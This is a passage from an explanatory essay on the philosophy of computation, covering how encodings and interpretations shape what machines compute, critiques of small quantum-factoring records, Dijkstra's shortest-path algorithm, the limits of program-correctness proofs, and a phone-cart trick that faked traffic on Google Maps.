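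They also respond to Kanai's slogan, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They agree that voltages act on one another whether or not anyone is watching. But they say "the right causal organisation" names a type that many different systems could belong to, and a mapmaker has to decide which ones do.

This argument about types seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to "acid". Chemists had to decide what that word would cover, but vinegar was sour and dissolved chalk long before they did. Similarly, people had to choose to take an interest in circuits whose output is high only when both inputs are, but their interest doesn't make any particular circuit behave that way. Bishop and Nasuto's claim that the physical facts can leave the choice of states open is better supported, since the three-range device is an example.

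Their other objection, which does not depend on types or labels, is that two systems could share a causal organisation while differing in what they physically are. Bishop and Nasuto believe that consciousness requires a living body's metabolism, through which a system maintains itself and has something at stake. They point out that a thermostat and a neuron both contain voltage changes that cause further changes, and that this gives us no reason to think either is conscious. Ma and Kanai leave open whether consciousness might need a particular kind of material. A logic gate could not settle that question, because both pairs accept every voltage in its table and agree that people give it the names "AND" and "OR".

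## Factoring a number

Factoring a whole number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to make it. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, where both factors are prime. Factoring is the simplest case because it is purely mathematical and anyone can check an answer with one multiplication. Even so, experts disagree about whether a quantum computer has ever factored 21, because they disagree about what a machine has to do to count as factoring.

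### Two descriptions of one run

The most basic method is trial division, which divides the number by each prime in turn until one leaves no remainder. In the interpreted description, a machine factoring 91 divides it by 2, 3 and 5, and gets a remainder of 1 each time. It then divides by 7, gets 13 with no remainder, and stops.

In the uninterpreted description, the machine has a register, a row of seven two-state devices, which starts in the pattern 1011011. For the last division, a second register holds the pattern 111, shifted as far left as it will go. The machine compares the two registers from left to right to find the first place where they differ. If the first register has the 1 there, or if the registers match, the machine subtracts the second pattern from the first and writes a 1. Otherwise it leaves the first register alone and writes a 0. It then shifts the second pattern one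 place to the right and repeats the process until 111 reaches the right end.

| First register | Second register | What happens | Mark written | Interpreted description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1011011 | 1110000 | no change | 0 | Sixteen sevens are 112, which is more than 91 |
| 1011011 | 0111000 | becomes 0100011 | 1 | Take away eight sevens (56), leaving 35 |
| 0100011 | 0011100 | becomes 0000111 | 1 | Take away four sevens (28), leaving 7 |
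| 0000111 | 0001110 | no change | 0 | Two sevens are 14, which is more than 7 |
| 0000111 | 0000111 | becomes 0000000 | 1 | Take away one seven, leaving nothing |

The marks from top to bottom are 01101, the binary numeral for 13. Even the word "subtracts" comes from arithmetic. An engineer could avoid it by listing what happens to the marks in each column, for instance that a 1 under a 1 leaves a 0.

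With the uninterpreted description, the engineer could predict every state of both registers but could not say why the machine uses the test patterns 10, 11, 101 and 111 and skips 100 and 110. It skips 100 (4) and 110 (6) because any number divisible by 4 or 6 is also divisible by 2, so once 2 has failed, 4 and 6 must fail too. Facts about numbers also explain why the machine can stop at 7. If 13 were not prime, it would be divisible by 2 or 3, and then 91 would be as well, which the earlier tests ruled out.

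### Numerals and their length

A machine handles numerals rather than numbers because only a numeral can be a row of voltages. The number 91 is 7 × 13 in every notation, but the notation affects how much work a machine must do to find the factors. In base seven, 91 is written as 160. The final zero shows that the number is a multiple of seven, just as a final zero in decimal shows that a number is a multiple of ten. A machine that used base seven could therefore find this factor by checking one digit. In binary, the last digit shows only whether the number is even.

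Encoding also affects how computer scientists classify a problem's difficulty. They measure a method by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps is always at most a constant times a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. It is exponential if adding a fixed number of digits keeps multiplying the number of steps.

A binary numeral with n digits stands for a number below 2ⁿ. If the number isn't prime, its smallest prime factor is no larger than its square root, so trial division may have to try divisors up to about 2^(n/2). That limit is about a thousand for 20 digits, a million for 40 and a billion for 60. The worst-case running time of trial division therefore grows exponentially with the length of the numeral.

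Now suppose the machine uses unary notation, in which N strokes stand for the number N. It still tries at most √N divisors, and it tests each one by crossing off strokes in groups. The number of steps per divisor is at most a fixed power of N. But the input is now N symbols long, so the same method runs in polynomial time.

Unary makes the input longer without making the machine any faster, and it is useless for large numbers. In RSA encryption, which protects much internet traffic, a public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who could factor the product could work out the private key. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the product in RSA-2048 has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. Writing it in unary would take more than 10⁶¹⁶ strokes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

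Smith concludes from this dependence on encoding that limits on computing concern how machines represent numbers, rather than anything fundamental to the numbers themselves. He is right about unary, but the choice among ordinary notations matters less than he suggests. A binary numeral is only about 3.3 times as long as the decimal numeral for the same number, and a machine can convert one to the other quickly. A method that runs in polynomial time in the length of one is therefore polynomial in the length of the other, and the same holds for any two bases above one. In any of these notations, the difficulty of factoring depends on arithmetic.

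### Which encodings are allowed

A more extreme encoding would write every number as a list of its prime factors, so that 91 became "7, 13". Factoring a number would then mean copying its list, and multiplying two numbers would mean joining their lists. But nobody could write the number from an RSA key in this encoding without factoring it first.

Smith's remark that unrestricted encodings make the halting problem trivial relies on the same trick. In the code described earlier, each program's name begins with a digit that shows whether the program stops. We can exclude this code by requiring a mechanical procedure, fixed in advance, that turns any program's ordinary text into its coded name. If such a procedure existed for this code, a machine could solve the halting problem for ordinary program texts by applying the procedure and reading the first digit of the result. That is provably impossible,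 so the procedure can't exist.

Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, argues that using this restriction to define computability is circular. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, manipulates symbols, so we have to correlate the symbols with numbers before we can say which function on numbers it computes. The correlation must be computable, or the machine could "compute" things that no machine can, so the definition already relies on the idea of computability. The halting example avoids this circle because program texts and coded names are both strings of symbols, and we can describe how a Turing machine turns one into the other without mentioning numbers. For arithmetic, people have to begin with a notation they already know how to use.

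Even when an encoding is computable, the factoring can be done during the encoding step. The factor-list encoding is computable because trial division will eventually produce the list for any number. To exclude it, we have to count the steps needed to convert an ordinary numeral into the encoding as part of factoring. This stricter test also excludes unary, because writing out the strokes takes exponentially many steps.

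### What multiplication can check

A machine can check its own answer by multiplying the factors. To multiply 111 by 1101, it adds 1101, 11010 and 110100, which gives 1011011, and compares this with the pattern it started from. It needs no sensor or outside information, because no event can change the factors of 91. A simulation of Bangalore's traffic, by contrast, can become inaccurate when a road closes.

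The check still depends on the encoding. If the strings are read from right to left, 1011011 stands for 109, which is prime, and 111 and 1101 stand for 7 and 11. The two patterns would still match, but under this reading the machine would not have multiplied anything and its answer would be wrong.

Checking the factors by multiplication does not show how the machine got them. A machine would pass this check if it had looked up 91 in a table, or if somebody had typed in 7 and 13. "It factored 91" can mean that the machine output a correct pair of factors or that it found them. Multiplication confirms only the first, and evidence for the second has to come from examining the mechanism.

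### Quantum circuits built from the answer

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that factors binary numerals in polynomial time, which no published method for ordinary computers does. It works by finding a period, as a small example shows. Take powers of 2 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 91:

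2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 37, 74, 57, 23, 46, 1

After the 1, the list repeats, so the period is 12. The number halfway through the period is 64, and 64² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 91, so 64² − 1, which is 63 × 65, is a multiple of 91. Neither 63 nor 65 is a multiple of 91, so each must share a factor with it. An ordinary computer can quickly find these common factors, 7 and 13.

For a large number, the list is far too long to write out. Shor's algorithm puts the quantum computer into a combination of states for many exponents at once, calculates the remainders for all of them together, and then applies a quantum Fourier transform. A measurement is then likely to give information that an ordinary computer can use to work out the period. Calculating the remainders is the slow part. If the period is odd or gives no useful factor, the user starts again with a base other than 2.

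Smolin, Smith and Vargo (2013), in *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer*, showed how to avoid almost all of this work by using the known factors to choose the base. Applied to 91, their method starts with 78, the multiple of 13 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, and subtracts 14, the multiple of 7 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. With the result, 64, as the base, the remainders alternate between 64 and 1, with a period of two. A single gate acting on two qubits can then do the whole calculation of remainders.

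A suitable base exists for the product of any two different odd primes. One such product is RSA-768, a challenge number with 768 binary digits. The smallest design that Smolin and colleagues cite would need 1,154 qubits to factor it without using the factors in advance. Their own version uses the factors, which were already known, and needs only two qubits. The second qubit is never measured, so measuring the first gives 0 or 1 at random, as a coin toss would. They tossed a penny 20 times and reported that they had factored RSA-768, then tossed a quarter 20 times and reported the same for a number with 20,000 binary digits.

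Even the coin was unnecessary, because anyone who has the base 64 can subtract 1 and find the common factor of 63 and 91, which is 7. The people who chose the base put all the information about the factors into it. The trick is like the factor-list encoding, except that the answer is in the circuit's design instead of the input.

Smolin and colleagues say that all earlier experiments benefited from this kind of "compiling" to some degree. A 2001 experiment factored 15 using bases chosen for their short periods, and a 2012 experiment did the same for 21. Smolin and colleagues accept that an ordinary computer can help design a quantum circuit, but they say it is "not legitimate for a compiler to know the answer". They recommend judging an experiment by the length of the period it finds rather than the size of the number it factors, since factoring 91 with base 2 is much more demanding than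 factoring RSA-768 with a specially chosen base.

Some experimenters now make the same point about their own circuits. *Demonstration of a Logical Architecture Uniting Motion and In-Place Entanglement* (2025) uses a pre-compiled version of Shor's algorithm and acknowledges that such circuits can't scale up, because designing them takes knowledge equivalent to having the answer.

### A home computer, an abacus and a dog

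Researchers have also claimed to factor much larger numbers with other quantum methods. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) set out to match the published records with a 1981 VIC-20 home computer, an abacus and a dog. The paper is a satire, but its calculations are real.

Their main target was a 2024 claim that a machine made by the company D-Wave had factored a 2,048-digit binary number, a size used in RSA. In all ten numbers in the D-Wave paper, the two prime factors were only 2 or 6 apart. Real RSA keys never have such close factors, because the standard for generating them requires the primes to be far apart.

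The number 91 has the same weakness, since its factors, 7 and 13, differ by 6. Both are 3 away from 10, so 91 is 10² − 3². Anyone who suspects this can add 9 to 91, take the square root of 100, and get the factors 10 − 3 and 10 + 3. If the factors differ by 2, adding 9 gives 8 more than a perfect square. For example, 35 + 9 is 44, or 6² + 8, so the factors of 35 are 6 − 1 and 6 + 1. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program that does this in 538 bytes, not counting the number itself. It factored all ten D-Wave numbers on an emulator of the VIC-20's processor, and they calculated that the original machine would have taken about 16.5 seconds for each.

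With the abacus, they divided 15 and 21 by 3. The dog, Scribble, barked three times, which they counted as factoring both numbers because they took three barks to mean the number 3, a factor of each. But Scribble would also have barked three times for 91, which is not divisible by 3, so his barks give a factor only if the tester sticks to multiples of three.

In other records, people did most of the work on an ordinary computer or on paper before the quantum device started. *Quantum factorization of 56153 with only 4 qubits* (2014) lays out the method that a 2012 experiment used on 143. The experimenters assumed that both factors had four binary digits, beginning and ending with 1. That left two unknown middle digits in each factor, p₂ and p₁ in one and q₂ and q₁ in the other. They wrote out the long multiplication, turned each column into an equation, and simplified the equations to these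 three:

p₁ + q₁ = 1

p₂ + q₂ = 1

p₂q₁ + p₁q₂ = 1

The quantum device had to find digits that satisfy the equations, which a reader can do by hand. If p₁ is 1, then q₁ is 0, so q₂ must be 1 and p₂ must be 0. The factors are 1011 and 1101 in binary, or 11 and 13. Gutmann and Neuhaus say that people later found far larger numbers that reduce to the same easy problem, including 56,153 and one with 54 decimal digits.

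They propose a stricter test. Someone outside the experiment multiplies two random primes of 64 or 128 bits, hands over the product and destroys the primes. The experimenters must then recover the primes for ten such products without using a computer to turn the problem into a different one.

Destroying the primes prevents anyone from designing the circuit with factors they already have. It would not be enough by itself, because an experimenter could first factor the number on an ordinary computer and then use the factors to design a two-qubit circuit. Gutmann and Neuhaus say that even a cheap Raspberry Pi can factor numbers of this size. The ban on preprocessing rules this out, but it needs careful wording, because Shor's algorithm itself uses an ordinary computer to choose the base and prepare the circuit. The rule Smolin and colleagues suggest is easier to defend, since it allows any preparation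 that doesn't depend on the factors.

### Whether a quantum computer has factored 21

In *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier took Gutmann and Neuhaus's paper to show that 35 is the largest number legitimately factored by a quantum computer, but the paper describes the 2019 attempt on 35 as a failure. The abstract of a talk at the OpenSSL Conference (2025) gives the record for Shor's algorithm as 21, set in 2012. The quantum-computing researcher Craig Gidney accepts neither figure. He argues in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (2025) that the experiments on 21 don't count because their designers used information equivalent to the factors to leave out the multiplications that produce the remainders.

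Gidney also explains why the step from 15 to 21 is so large. His circuit for 21 has 2,405 entangling gates, the difficult operations that link qubits, while the 2001 circuit for 15 has 21. To design such a circuit for 15 with base 2, an engineer squares the base repeatedly and keeps the remainder after dividing by 15, which gives 2, 4, 1, 1 and so on. The circuit multiplies by each of these numbers in turn, and multiplying by 1 requires no gates. For 21, the list is 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, with no 1s.

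Binary notation makes 15 even easier to factor. Because 15 is one less than 16, a machine can double a four-digit binary number modulo 15 by moving its leftmost digit to the right-hand end. For instance, 1011 (11) becomes 0111 (7), and twice 11 is 22, which is 7 more than 15. This shortcut depends on 15 being 1111 in binary, which anyone can see without knowing the factors.

The preparation nevertheless reveals the factors of 15. The list 2, 4, 1 shows that 4² leaves a remainder of 1, so 4 − 1 and 4 + 1 share factors with 15, and an engineer has 3 and 5 before turning on the quantum computer. The defence of Gidney's standard is that the same preparation would almost never reveal the factors of a large number, so the quantum computer would still have to find the period. But if the base is chosen with the help of the factors, the quantum computer has nothing left to find, however large the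 number is.

Gidney enjoyed Gutmann and Neuhaus's paper, but he rejects the conclusion that quantum computers haven't improved. He thinks factoring is currently a poor measure of progress because useful cases require error correction, which is still under development. He suggests watching whether error correction gets more reliable as engineers make the codes larger.

An experimenter can test whether a quantum computer contributed anything to a result by replacing its output with random numbers. *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* (Gidney, 2026) discusses a competition to break the largest possible key with Shor's algorithm, with elliptic-curve keys instead of RSA keys. The winner reported breaking a 15-bit key. Yuval Adam, a programmer, then replaced the program's calls to the quantum computer with random numbers, and the results were indistinguishable. Gidney found nothing wrong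 with how the circuit was built, but solving such a small problem takes so little luck that the program succeeds whether or not the quantum computer works. The program got "the right answer for the wrong reason", which can also happen in tests of AI systems.

Researchers were still factoring 15 in experiments published in 2026. *From Period Finding to Lattice Sampling* (2026) compares Shor's algorithm with a newer one by Oded Regev for factoring 15 on quantum hardware. *Demonstrating advantages of dynamic quantum circuits on a hybrid superconducting qubit-cavity processor* (2026) reports factoring 15 with six different bases, so the result didn't depend on picking a convenient one. However, the experimenters left out one round of measurement, because the fourth power of every such base leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15.

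Ordinary computers have factored far larger numbers. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 binary digits. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), he used a known method, the number field sieve, and about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time spread over many processors. AI coding agents helped to write and tune the software, but the sieve found the factors. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher factored RSA-896 using the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

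In November 2026, Elon Musk said he had heard that an AI laboratory might have broken RSA-2048. Business Standard found that no laboratory had publicly demonstrated this. A laboratory that had done it could publish the factors of a 2,048-bit challenge number without revealing its method, and anyone could check them by multiplying.

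## Finding the shortest route

A program that finds routes needs two interpretations. A factoring program needs only one, because the factors of 91 are the same whatever happens in the world. In the route program, patterns in the machine stand for a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines with a length on each line, and the graph stands for junctions and roads. Mathematicians can prove that a program finds the shortest path through any graph, but the proof doesn't show that the graph matches the roads. For example, a road may have closed after somebody mapped it.

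### Dijkstra's algorithm on four junctions

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published the standard method in 1959. Suppose a driver wants to get from A to D, and the program has a graph with these lengths in kilometres:

A–B 4, A–C 2, C–B 1, B–D 5, C–D 8

For each junction, the program records the length of the shortest path from A it has found so far. At each step it takes the unsettled junction with the smallest recorded length and settles it, which makes that length final. It then checks whether going through this junction gives a shorter path to any of its neighbours.

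| Junction settled | Best length to B | Best length to C | Best length to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0 | 4 | 2 | none yet |
| C, at 2 | 3, through C | 2 | 10, through C |
| B, at 3 | 3, through C | 2 | 8, through B |
| D, at 8 | 3, through C | 2 | 8, through B |

The program works backwards from D to get the route. It reached D through B, B through C, and C from A, so the answer is A–C–B–D, at 8 kilometres. The only three other paths that avoid repeating a junction are longer: A–B–D (9), A–C–D (10) and A–B–C–D (13).

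In an uninterpreted description of this run, the machine compares stored patterns, combines some of them by a fixed rule, and overwrites a pattern when the comparison has a certain result. One interpreted description mentions points, lengths and paths but no roads. "The program found the shortest path" can mean that it found the shortest path in the graph or that it found the shortest way to drive, and one can be true when the other is false.

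Suppose that workers close the road between C and B, and nobody enters the change into the program. It goes through the same steps and again outputs A–C–B–D, at 8 kilometres. The shortest open route is now A–B–D, at 9. A driver who follows the program's route finds a barrier at C, and the shortest way on is the direct road to D, for a total of 10.

### Misfires, wrong models and misreadings

A route can go wrong in three ways: the road may be closed, the machine may malfunction and fail to carry out the algorithm, or the reader may misunderstand a correct output.

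Suppose the hardware misfires. The machine has stored the best length to B as 0011, the binary numeral for 3, and an electrical disturbance changes it to 0111, or 7. The program now calculates the path to D through B as 12 kilometres, so it keeps the 10-kilometre path through C and answers A–C–D. This answer is wrong about the graph, and an engineer could discover the error without looking at a road, by running the program again or on another machine. A programmer's mistake, such as telling the machine to keep the larger of two lengths instead of the smaller, can also produce a wrong answer about the graph, even though the hardware is working perfectly.

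When the road is closed, every comparison the machine makes is still correct. Any working machine would output 8, and only someone who knew about the closure could tell that the answer was out of date.

A driver can misread the result even when the machine and the graph are both right. Suppose the lengths are in miles, but she takes the 8 to mean kilometres, and her car has enough charge for only 10 kilometres. She sets off on a journey of nearly 13 kilometres and runs out of charge on the way.

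Two faults can also partly cancel out. If the stored 3 turns into a 7 on a day when the road between C and B is closed, the program recommends A–C–D, which is open. A machine working correctly would have sent the driver to the closed road. So her arrival at D is only weak evidence that the machine worked.

American missile-warning systems have had all three kinds of fault. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, describes a faulty chip that put random digits into the count of Soviet missiles sighted. On another occasion, an operator mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a full-scale Soviet attack. When the main machine had a problem, the computer with the tape took over, and people briefly believed the simulated missiles were real. In Smith's main example, the moon set off a false alarm because the model was wrong.

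### The 1960 missile warning

On October 5, 1960, the early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back, which the system's designers had not foreseen. Thompson writes in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* that the Canadian air marshal in command took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. Smith adds that people tried to override the system when they first recognised the problem, but failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Neither account is first-hand, and Smith's comes from newspaper stories from that December, according to his notes.

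The radar had detected a real echo from the moon. The mistake was to interpret the echo as a sign of missiles, using a model that did not include the moon. Smith says that people doubted the warning because the system was new, international tensions weren't especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The radar could not have supplied any of this information.

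Smith thinks the false alarm could have happened even if somebody had proved the warning program correct, because such a proof compares the program with a specification, and the same people would have written both with the same picture of the sky in mind.

### What a correctness proof covers

A specification states what result a program should produce, and the program states how to produce it. In Smith's example, the specification for a milk-delivery system requires one delivery to each store with the least total driving. The program would give the turns and stops. A proof of correctness shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

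One possible specification for Dijkstra's algorithm is that in any graph with no negative lengths, the final length recorded for each junction is the length of the shortest path to it from A. The proof starts at the moment when the program is about to settle some junction X at length d, on the assumption that all the lengths settled earlier are right. The remaining step is to show that no other path from A to X is shorter than d.

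1. Any such path must at some point leave the settled junctions for the first time. Call the junction it reaches at that point Y.
2. When the program settled the junction just before Y, it checked the line to Y. The length it has recorded for Y is therefore no greater than the length of the other path up to Y.
3. The program chose X because no unsettled junction had a smaller recorded length. So the length recorded for Y is at least d, and the other path is already at least d long when it reaches Y.
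4. No line has a negative length, so the rest of the path can't make it any shorter.

So no other path can be shorter than d, and the same reasoning applies each time the program settles a junction. Every step of the reasoning is about lengths and paths in the graph, so closing the road between C and B doesn't make any step false. The shortest path in the graph from A to D still has length 8.

The interpretation also determines whether the proof applies. Road lengths can't be negative, but if the numbers stand for battery charge used, some may be negative, because an electric car recovers some energy when it goes downhill. Suppose we replace the road between C and B with a one-way downhill road from B to C that returns 3 units of charge. The program still settles C at 2, but going to C through B would use only 4 − 3, or 1. The same program now gives a wrong answer because the proof assumes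 that none of the numbers are negative.

Smith objects to saying that these proofs establish "correctness". He prefers "relative consistency", because the proofs show only that two formal descriptions agree, and the specification is as likely to contain mistakes as the program. His example is a specification for factoring that asks for two numbers whose product is C. A program that always returns 1 and C satisfies it, so given 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, a program can still return −1 and −14. Similarly, a proof that a program finds the shortest path doesn't help a driver who wanted the quickest one, or one without low bridges.

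Smith still thinks the proofs are useful, partly because people who attempt them have to spell out their model and often discover mistakes as they do. For a route program, a proof can rule out the programmer's slip, but not a damaged memory, a closed road or a driver who confuses miles with kilometres.

Smith says that simulation can't expose a wrong model either, because the people who build the simulation draw on the same model. A company could test its route program on a million imaginary road closures, but it would have based them all on its own map. Smith says that computer science has a mathematical theory of how programs correspond to models but none of how models correspond to the world. This fairly describes what proofs leave out, but people can get evidence about a model without a general theory. A mapping company could send drivers to a random sample of a thousand roads and count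 how many differ from the map. This would give an error rate, though it wouldn't show whether the road between C and B is open today. Smith similarly recommends judging programs mainly by how reliable they are in real use.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Tony Hoare claimed that, in principle, people can work out everything a program will do from its text by deduction alone. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this idea on different grounds from Smith's. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that the term "program verification" relies on an ambiguity. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program in a machine causes physical events, which people can predict only from experience. Fetzer concluded that verification could never guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. Rapaport illustrates the point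 with an instruction to ring a bell. A proof might show that the machine will carry out the instruction, but not that the bell will ring, because a wire might be broken or the bell might have no clapper.

The article caused an uproar. Rapaport's bibliography of the dispute, *Can Programs Be Verified?*, lists 14 letters about the article in the same journal in 1989, one of them signed by ten people. According to Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, some of the letters accused Fetzer of knowing nothing about the subject or the editor of irresponsibility in publishing him, while others made arguments.

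William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young granted that physical gates don't always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but said the difference is too small to matter. If it did matter, they argued, nobody could use mathematics to describe any physical thing, and physics would be impossible. They regarded verification as a science whose predictions about programs are very accurate but not mathematically certain. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought that the advocates of verification had oversold it, and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program will work for an explanation of why it must.

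Barwise, a logician, thought that both sides tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models, though he found Fetzer clearer about the difference than his opponents. He called this mistake the Fallacy of Identification. Theorems are about the model, and they apply to a physical machine only as far as the model fits it. Barwise didn't think this problem was special to computing. People designed computers and understand how they work, so models of computers tend to fit better than most models in applied mathematics.

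These replies answer Fetzer's argument well, which supports a weaker conclusion than he drew. A proof can't make engineers certain how a physical machine will behave, but nothing else can either, and they can still have excellent reasons to expect the next run to match the proof. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, avoids the ambiguity by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a device.

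The replies don't address Smith's argument, though. Fetzer questions whether the machine will carry out the algorithm, so it is reasonable to answer him that gates are very reliable. But Smith questions whether the model fits the world outside the machine. If the road between C and B is closed, every gate in the computer can match its mathematical counterpart exactly and the driver will still reach a barrier. Barwise's point about well-fitting models doesn't help here either, because the computer's designers didn't design the road network and don't control when its roads close.

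Later experience with verified software fits this division. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) returns to the dispute 36 years after he co-signed one of the letters. He says Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He asked a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what people still test in seL4, an operating-system kernel (the central program that controls a computer's hardware for other programs) whose functions are all verified. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, how it works with other software, and whether its functions are the ones people intended. Paulson says bugs don't seem to turn up in the verified code.

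The test of what people intended is the closest to Smith's concern. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist and one of the ten signatories in 1989, later wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", in a passage Daylight quotes on his blog. She adds that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

### One algorithm for roads, packets and radio links

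If the proof is only about the graph, it holds for anything a graph can stand for. Open Shortest Path First (OSPF), a common protocol for directing data inside large networks, also uses Dijkstra's algorithm. Here the points stand for routers, the devices that pass packets of data along, and the lines for the links between them. The numbers are what OSPF calls costs, which network administrators often set lower for faster links. Each router sends the others a list of its links, builds a graph from all the lists, and runs the algorithm on it. With the costs in the example, packets from A to D would go through C and B.

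The numbers can also represent quantities that people would ordinarily multiply. Suppose a line of length n stands for a radio link that delivers a message with probability 0.9ⁿ, and that the links fail independently. The chance that a message gets through a whole path is the product of the chances for its links, so adding the lengths gives the exponent for the path. A–C–B–D, with a length of 8, delivers a message with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent, compared with about 39 per cent for A–B–D, with a length of 9. The program that finds the shortest drive therefore also finds the most reliable chain of radio links, in the same way that a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths.

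The algorithm works the same way whatever the graph describes, but the subject can affect how easily people keep the graph accurate. Routers that use OSPF send their neighbours short hello messages, typically every ten seconds. If somebody cuts the cable between C and B, the messages stop, and after about 40 seconds the routers treat the link as dead and inform the others. They all run the algorithm again, and packets go by A–B–D at a cost of 9. A cut cable affects the routers at each end directly, but a closed road doesn't affect a route program unless a person or sensor reports it. Even with OSPF the graph can be wrong, because an administrator can set up a router to announce a connection that doesn't work, and the other routers will send packets to it.

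Rapaport recounts a more extreme case that the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined in 1978, following a suggestion by Georges Rey. One computer simulates the Six-Day War and another simulates a game of chess, but both go through exactly the same internal steps. If this is possible, nobody could tell from the steps alone whether a machine was simulating the war or the chess game.

Nobody seems to have built such a pair, and doing so would be very hard. Every state of the war would have to match a position on the board, and every change in the war a legal move, so the simulation could include only facts about the war that have a counterpart in chess. Rapaport's real example is a method for analysing X-ray images of crystals that also solves Sudoku puzzles, but only after a few modifications. Roads and packets are better evidence for Fodor's point, because the same program can find paths for both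 without modification. The program is about roads on one occasion because of where the numbers came from and what people do with the answer.

Rapaport asks whether such cases contain one algorithm or two. The AND/OR gate is a small example of the same problem of individuation. Rapaport suggests separating the question "Which machine is this?" from the question "What does it do?" The first has a single answer, given in terms of the rules by which the machine manipulates marks. The second can also be answered in terms of those rules, but it has a further answer for every interpretation.

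### Whether a program's purpose belongs to the program

Rapaport asks whether algorithms have the form "Do P" or "To accomplish G, do P." The question matters more for a route program than it did for his spreadsheet. The philosopher Raymond Turner doubts that anyone can say what a program is without mentioning what it is for. Robin Hill, a former student of Rapaport's, also thinks the purpose is part of the algorithm, because potential users need to understand the task as well as the steps.

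Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, replies to Turner that programs need not have purposes. A program that does arbitrary, unconnected sums on its input would still be a program. If a programmer means to compute one function but mistakenly computes another, the result is still a perfectly good expression of some algorithm.

He admits that instructions can be hard to follow without knowing their purpose. When his wife opened a restaurant, she wrote instructions for the morning's paperwork and banking, and he couldn't fill the gaps in them unless he knew why each task had to be done. He concludes that she had given him only a sketch of an algorithm. If she had filled in every gap, as a programmer must for a machine, he could have done the work without knowing what it was for.

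Dijkstra's algorithm has no gaps of this kind, but a driver following its route may still meet a closed road. A driver who knew only the list of turns would be stuck at C, while one who knew the goal was to reach D could look for another way. So a complete set of instructions removes the need for understanding only in situations its writer planned for.

Rapaport seems right that we can identify a program and predict what it will do without mentioning a purpose, but we need one to say that it has failed. How we word the purpose also affects what we blame. On the day of the road closure, the program fails if its purpose is to find the shortest drive, but if its purpose is to find the shortest path in the graph, it succeeds and the fault lies with whoever maintains the graph. A company might prefer the narrower wording and its customers the wider one.

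Stuart Shapiro, a colleague of Rapaport's, proposes writing the purpose into the program's preconditions, which must be true before it runs for its result to be right. Rapaport's example is a recipe for hollandaise sauce, borrowed from the philosopher Carol Cleland. The recipe works on Earth but might leave a mess of egg and oil on the Moon, so its precondition should say that the cook is on Earth. A route program's precondition might be that every line in the graph stands for an open road of the stated length. People can then see what to check, but they still have to check it. Smith would add that nobody could list every precondition. He points out that a specification for a refrigerator would have to rule out putting a toaster inside it, using it in outer space and spinning it at high speed.

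### Phones that stood for cars

Engineers can reduce the risk of a wrong model by giving a program feedback from the world. Rapaport watched a demonstration in which a robot dropped a misplaced block, and its program carried on because it had no sensor to detect the loss. But a sensor's signals also need an interpretation. Smith describes traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal and often miss bicycles, which contain too little. He also saw a light change when a slow tractor was only halfway across the junction.

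Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the locations and speeds of phones. In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulled a small handcart containing 99 second-hand smartphones along nearly empty streets. The phones were running Google Maps, and the map showed the streets changing from green to red, the colour for a traffic jam. The phones in the cart supplied the data that Google Maps uses as a sign of traffic, although there were few vehicles on the streets.

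The evidence comes from Weckert's own video, so it doesn't show how often the trick would work or how many phones it needs. Google didn't dispute the video, and joked that it could already tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but hadn't quite worked out travel by wagon.

In the example graph, the cart has the opposite effect to a closed road. Suppose the numbers are minutes, and the phones raise Google's estimate for the road between C and B from 1 to 3. The estimate for the path through C and B is now 10 minutes, so the program recommends A–B–D, which takes 9, although a driver could still take the first path in 8. The phones reported their positions accurately and the algorithm worked correctly, but the model of the traffic was wrong because Google had interpreted a crowd of slow phones as a line of slow cars.

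Weckert pointed out that a false jam can also affect real traffic, because drivers who follow the map will avoid the street. A street that looks full on the map may therefore be emptier than usual. In that case, what the program represents depends partly on what its map has shown drivers.

### A collapsed bridge in North Carolina

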